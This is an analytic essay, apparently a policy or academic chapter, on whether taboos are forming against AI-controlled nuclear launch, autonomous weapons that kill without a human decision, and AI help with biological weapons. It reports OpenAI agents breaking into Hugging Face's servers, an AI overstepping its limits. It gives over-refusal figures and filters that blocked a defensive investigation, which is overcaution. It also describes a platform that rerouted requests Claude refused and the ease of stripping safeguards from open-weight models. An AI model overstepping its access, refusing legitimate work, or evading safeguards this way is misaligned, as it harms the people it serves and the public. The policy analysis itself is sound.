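
The Soviet decision to keep officers in Perimeter is the best evidence of restraint under temptation, because the designers had considered a fully automatic system and had a strong reason to want one. But they may have kept the officers only because they feared a malfunction, and they gave up very little by doing so, since the officers would have delayed a launch by a few minutes at most.

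The temptation to automate launch is greatest today for a country with a small arsenal and a leader who fears assassination. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. This may mean a standing order to human crews rather than a machine. Even so, the government would hardly have chosen the word "automatically" if it considered automatic launch shameful.

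Moral objections to AI control of nuclear launch come mostly from people without nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as Klare reports. The nuclear-armed states write more about responsibility, oversight and preventing unauthorised actions. Those are good reasons for keeping humans in control, but a sufficiently reliable machine could meet most of these concerns.

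The idea can also be discussed openly, which Paul thinks a real taboo would prevent. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which proposed an AI system that could order retaliation when the president had no time to. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the proposal. He was otherwise among the keenest advocates of military AI, so his rejection suggests that nuclear launch was already seen as a separate case.

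There has been no known breach to condemn, but the reaction to Perimeter gives some idea of what to expect. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system still existed. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, unashamedly alluded to the "Dead Hand", Perimeter's nickname, as a threat during a public quarrel with Trump. Trump called his statements highly provocative and said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. He objected to the threat but didn't mention leaving part of a launch to a machine.

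## Killing without a human decision

Armed forces have used autonomous weapon systems for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles or attack radars. A taboo on killing without a human decision would therefore have to forbid only part of an existing practice. The most promising dividing line is between weapons that attack people and weapons that attack objects.

### Mistakes and dignity

The more familiar moral argument against these weapons is that they would attack the wrong people. The laws of war allow attacks on enemy fighters but forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, a rule that lawyers call distinction. Campaigners argue that machines can't follow it. A camera can recognise a rifle, but the man holding it may be a farmer guarding his animals, and a soldier who has put up his hands is no longer a lawful target.

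In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer accepted that no foreseeable software understood enough about social context to tell civilians from combatants. They still advised campaigners to stop relying on that argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that piloted drones hit the wrong people in 6 attacks out of 100 and autonomous drones in 12. The argument then supports keeping human pilots. But if better software reduced the autonomous figure to 3, the same reasoning would support autonomous drones, and campaigners who had used no other argument would have no case left against them.

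Rosert and Sauer also dislike what this argument would allow. If harm to civilians is the only objection, an army may send machines to kill soldiers wherever there are no civilians, such as on the high seas.

They would rather put human dignity first. In their view, a machine that selects a person as a target treats her as an object, a set of data that fits a category, and does not understand what it means to take a life. They think this wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian, and that greater accuracy does not make it acceptable. A taboo needs an objection of this kind, which condemns the act itself, because the argument about mistakes can support a rule only until the machines improve.

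One objection is that the soldier is dead whether or not a human made the decision. Rosert and Sauer reply that without a human decision the death is arbitrary. They add that a society in which nobody bears the burden of killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. The point about society is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the victim knows, and a soldier hit by a drone rarely learns who or what chose him.

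Older weapons cause more trouble for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a square on a map doesn't consider any particular person in it, and a landmine has no operator when someone steps on it. Yet few people say that artillery insults human dignity. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to kill whoever was there, but an officer who sends out an autonomous drone arguably does the same.

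A strict dignity rule would be hardest to defend if machines made fewer mistakes than people do. An army following the rule would have to keep using pilots and accept the additional civilian deaths. Rosert and Sauer are committed to this result because they say that delegating the decision to kill is unacceptable under any circumstances, though they think such accurate machines are unlikely.

They expect arguments about dignity to persuade the public, whose dislike of these weapons they describe as mostly visceral. They cite polls in which 55 percent of Americans opposed the weapons in 2013 and 71 percent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in 2018. The experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf is less encouraging, since telling people about a lower error rate changed their minds and reminding them about dignity had little effect.

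The reminder may have had little effect because people had already considered the point. But anyone who thought the method wrong in itself would have had little reason to change their mind because of a lower error rate. A better measure of the dignity objection would be how many people still prefer the pilot after hearing that pilots and machines make equally few mistakes. Unless they disbelieve the figures, these people must object to something other than error.

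### The case for allowing them

Russia argued against new rules in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for that autumn's conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*), the Russian delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and thought autonomy had big humanitarian advantages. He agreed that humans should control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

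Under existing law, an attack on civilians is a crime whether a pilot or a program aims the weapon. But the law also requires proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and it assumes that somebody makes this judgment. Suppose an officer launches a drone at nine o'clock to look for tanks, and at eleven it finds one beside a school bus. She may have judged correctly at nine, but she didn't know about the bus. If the drone can't weigh the harm to the children against the advantage of destroying the tank, nobody has judged whether this attack is proportionate.

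Autonomous weapons may well be more precise at some tasks. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and a machine with no crew can risk waiting for a better view. But precision protects civilians only if the army wants to avoid hitting them. Russia praised these advantages two months after one of its drones, aimed by software, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

Jamming probably matters most to armies at war. Under a ban limited to autonomous weapons aimed at people, drones could still search for tanks, guns and radars without a radio link, but they couldn't hunt infantry when their radio links are jammed. That is a serious loss in a war where drones attack individual soldiers every day, but much smaller than giving up autonomy altogether.

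### Comparison with lasers and landmines

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. It looks at how campaigners described each weapon, who supported the campaigns, and where states negotiated.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
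|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" is memorable but sounds like science fiction |
| Visible harm | Blindness, which people already feared | Lost limbs, shown in photographs and hospital data | No characteristic injury and no famous pictures |
| Type of weapon | Fairly easy to recognise | Fairly easy to recognise | A function that almost any weapon could acquire |
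| Legal principle for grafting | Weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering | Weapons must distinguish soldiers from civilians | Human control, which is not yet a binding principle |
| Influential organisations | The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch | Both, with over a thousand other groups | Human Rights Watch and about 160 groups; the Red Cross was moving closer |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France; later the United States | Canada, with Belgium and others | No champion; 30 states supported a ban |
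| Negotiations | Inside the CCW | Began in the CCW; finished outside it, where a two-thirds vote was possible | Inside the CCW, by consensus |

Rosert and Sauer thought it sensible for campaigners against autonomous weapons to copy earlier campaigns' methods of organising and lobbying, but a mistake to describe these weapons as another category of inhumane weapon. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, and the same weapon may operate with more autonomy on one day than on another.

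Landmines were also hard to campaign against, because armies had long considered them lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners changed this view with evidence from field hospitals and studies finding that mines had little effect on who won. A comparable study is unlikely to discredit autonomous weapons while armies in Ukraine are finding them useful.

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners change their strategy by making human dignity their main argument, asking for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and pressing for majority votes inside the CCW, whose text doesn't strictly require consensus.

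A campaign can also alarm people in ways that don't help it. Scholars say that someone securitizes an issue when they present it as a threat grave enough to call for exceptional measures. According to the argument about over-securitization, this can create a strong public stigma without leading to a ban. An open letter of 2015 described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. That description may make citizens want a ban, but it may also convince a defence minister that her country needs the weapons. Comparisons to the Terminator also make it easy for a government to share the public's horror and then say that its own drones are nothing like that.

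The argument is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that armies find these weapons useful. Nuclear weapons carry a powerful stigma even though the states that own them reject a ban. A taboo can therefore exist without a ban, so over-securitization would be a bigger problem for a treaty than for a taboo.

### Votes and negotiations in 2026

The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group finished the draft in early September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as a non-binding text that could open the way to treaty negotiations.

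An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives a good idea of what the group was discussing. ("GGE on LAWS" is the group's official abbreviation.) It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the type of target beforehand. It forbids their use in three situations:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war.
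- Its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as those laws require.
- The target is civilians or civilian objects.

Existing law already forbids most of this, so the draft has the same weakness as the cyber norm. Under its more practical provisions, on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. A time limit would help in the school bus case, because an officer can predict the next ten minutes better than the next two hours.

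The duty to keep humans in control is close to what Rosert and Sauer wanted, but the draft doesn't mention dignity, only "ethical considerations". It also says that states "should" use these weapons only against "military objects", but doesn't include this limit among its prohibitions.

Some governments weakened the text at the end. Austria complained at the September meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The United States had sought more flexibility on several points, including human judgment.

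The Red Cross wants a much clearer line. ICRC (2026), a working paper it presented to the group, recommends banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A petrol station is civilian by nature, even when an army refuels there, so the second rule would forbid a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which a ban on targeting people might not. In a joint appeal in August, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

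By then, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were willing to begin negotiations from the expert group's text. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

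The same report quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, who thinks China is being deliberately ambiguous. China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which commits it to very little now. The United States had proposed an alternative in early October, a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Campaigners and the Red Cross wanted to finish within a year.

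The CCW's review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Its members decide by consensus, so the few opponents had far more influence than in the First Committee. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". It lists the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and Africanews adds Israel. The day before the conference ended, the American treasury secretary had spoken of an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in major military operations, but the United States evidently saw no need to make such a principle binding.

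The new mandate gives experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the problem would not settle the remaining disputes. The new mandate is a little better because it requires the group to develop an instrument, but the same governments can still block a binding one in 2028.

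In 2020, Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban. Support has grown a great deal since then, though the vote is not directly comparable with that count, because a government can vote to negotiate rules without wanting to ban anything. The number of states voting yes was well above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. But three of the most important military powers in this field voted no and a fourth abstained, which means few of the states critical to the norm have accepted it.

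### Norms that armies make in practice

Soldiers and engineers are deciding in practice how much human control weapons need while diplomats discuss how much to require. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), criticise theories in which norms arise mainly from public argument. They argue that people also learn what is appropriate by designing, testing and using weapons. These everyday standards can conflict with the law and public expectations.

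Suppose an army gives the crew of an air-defence system ten seconds to cancel an attack. The crew almost never cancels one, and the system works. The army calls this "human supervision" in its training manual, and the engineers who design the next system treat ten seconds as normal. A few years later, a diplomat cites the system as an example of responsible human control. Ten seconds has become the standard without anyone having argued that it is enough time for a moral decision.

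Air defence offers evidence for this. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The operators had some power to intervene, but little time or information to question the computer's mistaken identifications. Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), concluded from a study of air-defence systems that automation had gradually reduced operators to a minimal role, and that states had come to accept this as appropriate.

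The standard may also have fallen for attacks on people. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. A person approved every attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But if the officers were telling the truth, the human decision that a taboo would protect had sometimes already become little more than a quick check.

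The best-documented practice in Ukraine is the use of software that keeps a drone on a target a pilot has marked, which is more limited than some headlines suggest. Even the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently not looking for people. Africanews reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but are not widely used. News coverage also mentions Sudan and the Middle East, usually without enough detail to show which decisions were automated.

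American policy leaves room for military practice to determine how much human control is enough. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't forbid them. If officers come to regard ten seconds of supervision as appropriate, the Pentagon can accept less human control without changing the directive.

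The directive does treat people and objects differently. It exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, such as those that defend a ship against missiles. The 2012 version expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from that exemption, and the 2023 version limits it to weapons that attack equipment. An American weapon designed to select people as targets therefore needs special approval, which senior officials may give.

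In September 2026 the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neglect had made poison gas less useful to Britain, whereas a separate command would tend to make autonomous weapons more useful, because its officers' careers and budgets would depend on finding uses for them.

Practice doesn't always weaken a norm. Tannenwald argues that each crisis without a nuclear attack strengthened the precedent against one, and armies that always required a person to approve attacks on people could build a similar record. People can also keep objecting to something that happens often, as they do with bribery. Bode and Huelss's theory is most convincing where the public can't see the practice, because the people who might object don't know that the standard has changed.

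### Testing for a taboo

There is no taboo on autonomous weapons aimed at objects, and little sign that one is forming. Armies already use them, and hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for a ship to shoot down a missile automatically. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, since the last century, and other countries have not shunned it for that. Objections to these weapons usually concern the people who might be near the target.

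The evidence is more mixed for weapons that select people as targets. South Korea has tested armed sentry robots on its border with the North, where almost anyone approaching from the other side could be an enemy. Reports have differed on whether the robots could fire by themselves, but their manufacturer said a person had to approve. That looks like restraint in a place where automatic fire would be tempting, although soldiers were already on guard nearby, so the army gave up little by keeping them in charge.

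Ukraine is a harder test because jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use drones that choose whom to kill. If neither army uses them widely, one reason may be that the software can't reliably tell friend from foe when soldiers on both sides wear similar clothes and hide. Even an army that cared nothing for civilians would want to avoid killing its own soldiers. Restraint would be better evidence of a norm if it continued after the software could tell the two sides apart.

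Moral objections are common in the public debate. President Macron of France told *Wired* magazine in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons and that a human should make the decision to attack, and Pope Leo XIV has joined the campaign against them. Both object to letting machines decide to kill, as well as to the mistakes machines might make. But the governments that opposed binding rules talk about existing law, flexibility and military advantages, and nothing in their public positions suggests that they find killing without a human decision unthinkable.

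Nobody has proved that a weapon has killed a particular person without a human decision, so governments have had no clear breach to condemn. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 denied that the drone could make autonomous strikes. This is a small sign of stigma, because companies don't usually deny a selling point unless it has become embarrassing. It would have been a stronger sign if other governments had asked Turkey to explain.

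## Help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Most of the public already finds biological, chemical and nuclear weapons horrifying, so people who oppose AI help with them only have to argue that helping someone make such a weapon is part of the same wrong. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a harder task, because they have to convince people that a fairly new act is shameful.

### Borrowing an old stigma

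The Red Cross built its case against blinding lasers on the existing stigma against gas, and the same method suits AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. The method should be easier to use here than it was with lasers, because a pathogen that someone makes into a weapon with a chatbot's help is a biological weapon like any other, while a blinding laser only resembles gas.

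A taboo against helping is difficult to establish because stigma falls mainly on whoever uses the weapon, and the helper may be several steps away. Helpers are sometimes stigmatized too. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes after finding that he had sold Iraq a chemical knowing it would be used to make mustard gas. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day usually doesn't know what a particular user wants, and people may see the company as more like a library than an accomplice.

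Existing taboos apply less clearly to AI help with nuclear weapons, because the nuclear taboo doesn't cover designing them, which several governments employ scientists to do without disgrace. A norm against AI help would have to be based on the rule against spreading nuclear weapons to more countries, which rests more on law and self-interest than on disgust. Making a nuclear weapon also takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply, so most of the debate about AI concerns biology.

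### What existing law says about helping

Four international rules already forbid some kinds of help.

| Rule | Who it binds | Help it forbids | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises | Helping a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them | Help from other countries, and help to individuals |
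| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | States that have joined | Helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire the weapons | Advice to individuals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | States that have joined | Helping "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids | Reaches companies only through national law |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Supporting individuals or groups that seek any of these weapons; states must also outlaw assisting them | Each state writes its own law |

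Suppose a man asks an American company's chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous and gets an answer. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor Resolution 1540 binds the company directly. The American government has not helped a foreign state, so it has not broken Article III of the Convention. But the Convention requires governments to prevent people on their territory from making biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires them to have laws against assisting such people.

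Guilt under those national laws usually depends on what the helper knew. American law, for example, makes it a crime to "knowingly" assist a foreign state or an organisation in acquiring a biological weapon. A company that did not know what its customer was planning has probably not committed that crime. The company would face a much greater risk of prosecution if its staff had investigated the customer's account, discovered his purpose and let him continue.

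A law based on what a company knows therefore mainly affects companies that monitor their users, and hardly affects a company that publishes its model and can't see who uses it. Governments could correct this under Resolution 1540, which requires them to control "related materials", including technology on their own control lists. They could add dangerous models to those lists, but the resolution doesn't require them to.

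### Who could break the norm

The most obvious violators are users who want to kill people. Disgrace won't deter them, and what they are doing is already a serious crime. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls that attack because experts worry that AI could make similar ones easier. It also cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used chatbots from five companies for work that included designing explosive devices.

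A state could also secretly build an AI system for weapons research. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, considers state programmes harder to stop than individuals, and suggests raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. A separate norm about AI is unlikely to stop a government that is willing to do that.

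Stigma is most likely to work against a developer that releases a capable model without adequate safeguards, because the leading developers are few and well known, and they need customers, employees and the goodwill of governments.

A rule for these companies would work differently from a non-use norm among states. When nuclear-armed states hold back, each gains from the others' restraint, and even if only eight of the nine do so, they still spare a great many people. A company whose chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous is acting more like a pharmacist who won't sell poison to a suspicious customer. Such refusals can fail because of a single careless supplier, since a user refused by nine out of ten AI developers can go to the tenth.

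Some users already switch models automatically when one refuses a request. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes an intermediary platform that gave people access to Anthropic's model, Claude. Whenever Claude rejected a request, the platform passed it to other models with more permissive safeguards.

On the other hand, the countries where AI developers are based could turn a norm for developers into law, whereas nobody can order nuclear-armed states to obey a rule.

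### What developers have promised

The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Both companies also have technical safeguards, such as software that detects and blocks suspicious questions. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor accounts and run trusted access programmes, in which they vet people before letting them use a model's more advanced abilities.

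Developers base the strictness of their safeguards partly on capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" threshold if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy that year called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons.

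Neither company said at first that a model had definitely crossed its threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A notable uplift in its trials with novices contributed to the decision, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("LLMs" are large language models, and "in silico" means on a computer). In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for a similar reason, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

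Experts clearly benefited in later tests. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning a biological catastrophe when they had the model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

It is sensible to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive, but doing so makes these thresholds a poor basis for stigma. Other people can hardly accuse a company of crossing a line when the company can't tell whether its model has crossed it.

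Some developers have told the public much less. By spring 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, had apparently released no such thresholds and no results from tests for biological risk. Meta had disclosed that it ran a trial with novices for its Llama 4 model, but not the results. Researchers in China share the concern. In July 2026 a team led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a warning, *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu et al., 2026).

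### How much the help adds

The best evidence on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked without guidance and did not handle a dangerous virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

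Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

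The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models that are now more than a year old. But the participants' work was easier than a real attacker's, because they didn't have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals can't explain why AI helped so little.

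One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, points to another cause. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer, better models may not help much if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, but they probably will if it was bad advice.

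AI has a much larger effect on work that people do at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. However, the study had only 57 participants, and none of them had to make anything work in a laboratory.

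*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. That makes the norm harder to apply, because these people are also the most likely to have a good reason for asking.

It is still uncertain how much any of this raises the risk of an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make the weapon work and release it, and nobody can safely test the whole sequence. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who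 do rarely have the skill and resources for a biological attack. Experts disagree about the risk from AI partly because they disagree about how much that lack of skill has protected everyone else.

Uplift will also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will have no reliable record of what people could do without it. They may have to recruit volunteers and keep AI away from half of them, as Hong and colleagues did.

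### Questions that honest biologists ask

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can also contribute to vaccines. Singh reports that the application described the researchers as civilians, though the work had links to a military research institute.

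Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and couldn't be certain of their purpose either.

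The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose is hard to apply to requests for AI help. An inspector can compare a factory's stock of chlorine with the amount of water it treats, but an AI company sees only a conversation. A weapons scientist may be able to describe his work as vaccine research without saying anything false.

Help also comes in degrees. A model might explain how vaccines work, summarise published papers, work out why an experiment failed, or plan research that would make a virus more dangerous. Almost nobody objects to explaining vaccines, but few people would give an anonymous stranger the research plan. Much of the help biologists want from AI lies between these extremes.

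A model that refuses too much turns away people with harmless questions. Beam, a new American model, refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, according to the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These averages cover many kinds of harm, not just biology. If the same rates applied to 100,000 biology questions, 10 of them from people planning an attack, Beam would turn away about 9 of the 10, along with roughly 18,500 harmless questions.

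An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 11.1 percent chance of getting an answer, six attempts would give him about an even chance of getting at least one. Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, and a company that monitors accounts might notice him.

Under trusted access, AI developers consider who is asking as well as what they ask, which reduces the burden on honest biologists. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a large investment in this approach. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, while Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models.

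But vetting can fail when the danger comes from a qualified scientist. The FBI concluded that a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would presumably have passed vetting. Vetting could also exclude good scientists at small or little-known institutions, particularly in poorer countries.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on the company controlling its model. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of the leading closed models. Removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", she says in the RAND interview. Researchers are trying to develop safeguards that users can't remove, but she thinks it is unclear whether they will succeed.

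A strict rule against releasing any model that could give dangerous help once someone removes its safeguards might therefore rule out the most capable open-weight models altogether. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face needed one that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

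Developers could leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would learn less from it. But this might make the model less useful to biologists, and an attacker could add some of the material back.

Unlike most breaches involving AI, the release of an open-weight model is easy to see. The developer announces it, and anyone can test the model, as Guerra's team did. A norm against releasing untested models would therefore avoid much of the attribution problem that affects the norms on drones and cyber attacks. But the release can't be undone, because people keep their copies.

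Developers might still weaken the norm in small steps. Reflection compared Beam's biological risk with that of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that was already available, and a small trial found no significant difference. Measuring the danger a new model adds is reasonable, but if every developer may release a model 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. A small trial could easily miss a 10 percent increase. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 prevents this gradual drift because the baseline stays fixed.

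### Rules about use and rules about capability

Most countries that have written prohibitions on AI have not addressed what models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Its count includes guidance and bills as well as laws in force.

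| What the 127 prohibitions address | Number |
|---|---|
| How someone uses an AI system | 90 |
| What the system is capable of | 24 |
| The outcome | 13 |

Only one of the 127 rules concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 127 defines a capability level at which it takes effect, and 56 percent do not mention any way of detecting a breach. Ordinary criminal law generally forbids making a biological weapon by any method, including with a chatbot, which may be why governments saw no need for a special rule about AI.

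Another rule about use would add little, because it would apply to the terrorist, who is already breaking the law, and the authorities could enforce it only after he had misused the model. A rule about capability would instead apply to the developer, before the model's release. Schwab and colleagues note that international proposals for red lines focus mostly on capabilities, so negotiators would find few national rules to build on.

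Banning any model that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous would go too far, because a model without that ability probably couldn't help much with vaccines either. A better rule might forbid developers to give dangerous capabilities to people they can't identify or stop. Developers could then give trusted users access to such a model, but they couldn't release it openly.

The twenty jurisdictions would struggle to enforce such a rule against foreign developers. They could bar companies from selling or hosting the model locally, but they couldn't remove it from the internet. The rule would achieve little unless the countries where the leading models originate, mainly the United States and China, accepted it. RAND similarly finds that several defences against AI-assisted biological attacks lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

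### Is there already a taboo?

The moral case for a taboo is stronger here than for AI control of nuclear launch or killing without a human decision. American strategists have publicly proposed an AI "Dead Hand", and Russia defends autonomous weapons as humanitarian, but hardly anyone argues that a chatbot should help members of the public make a biological weapon. Even the companies that defended open-weight models acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and objected only to prohibition. People don't treat deliberately offering such help as a respectable option, so it is close to taboo in Paul's strict sense.

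People do not feel the same way about carelessly releasing a model. Developers discuss it in terms of refusal rates and added risk, as engineers discuss an ordinary hazard. They also defend a release by pointing out that a rival's model was already just as dangerous, which they wouldn't do if they thought the release was wrong in itself.

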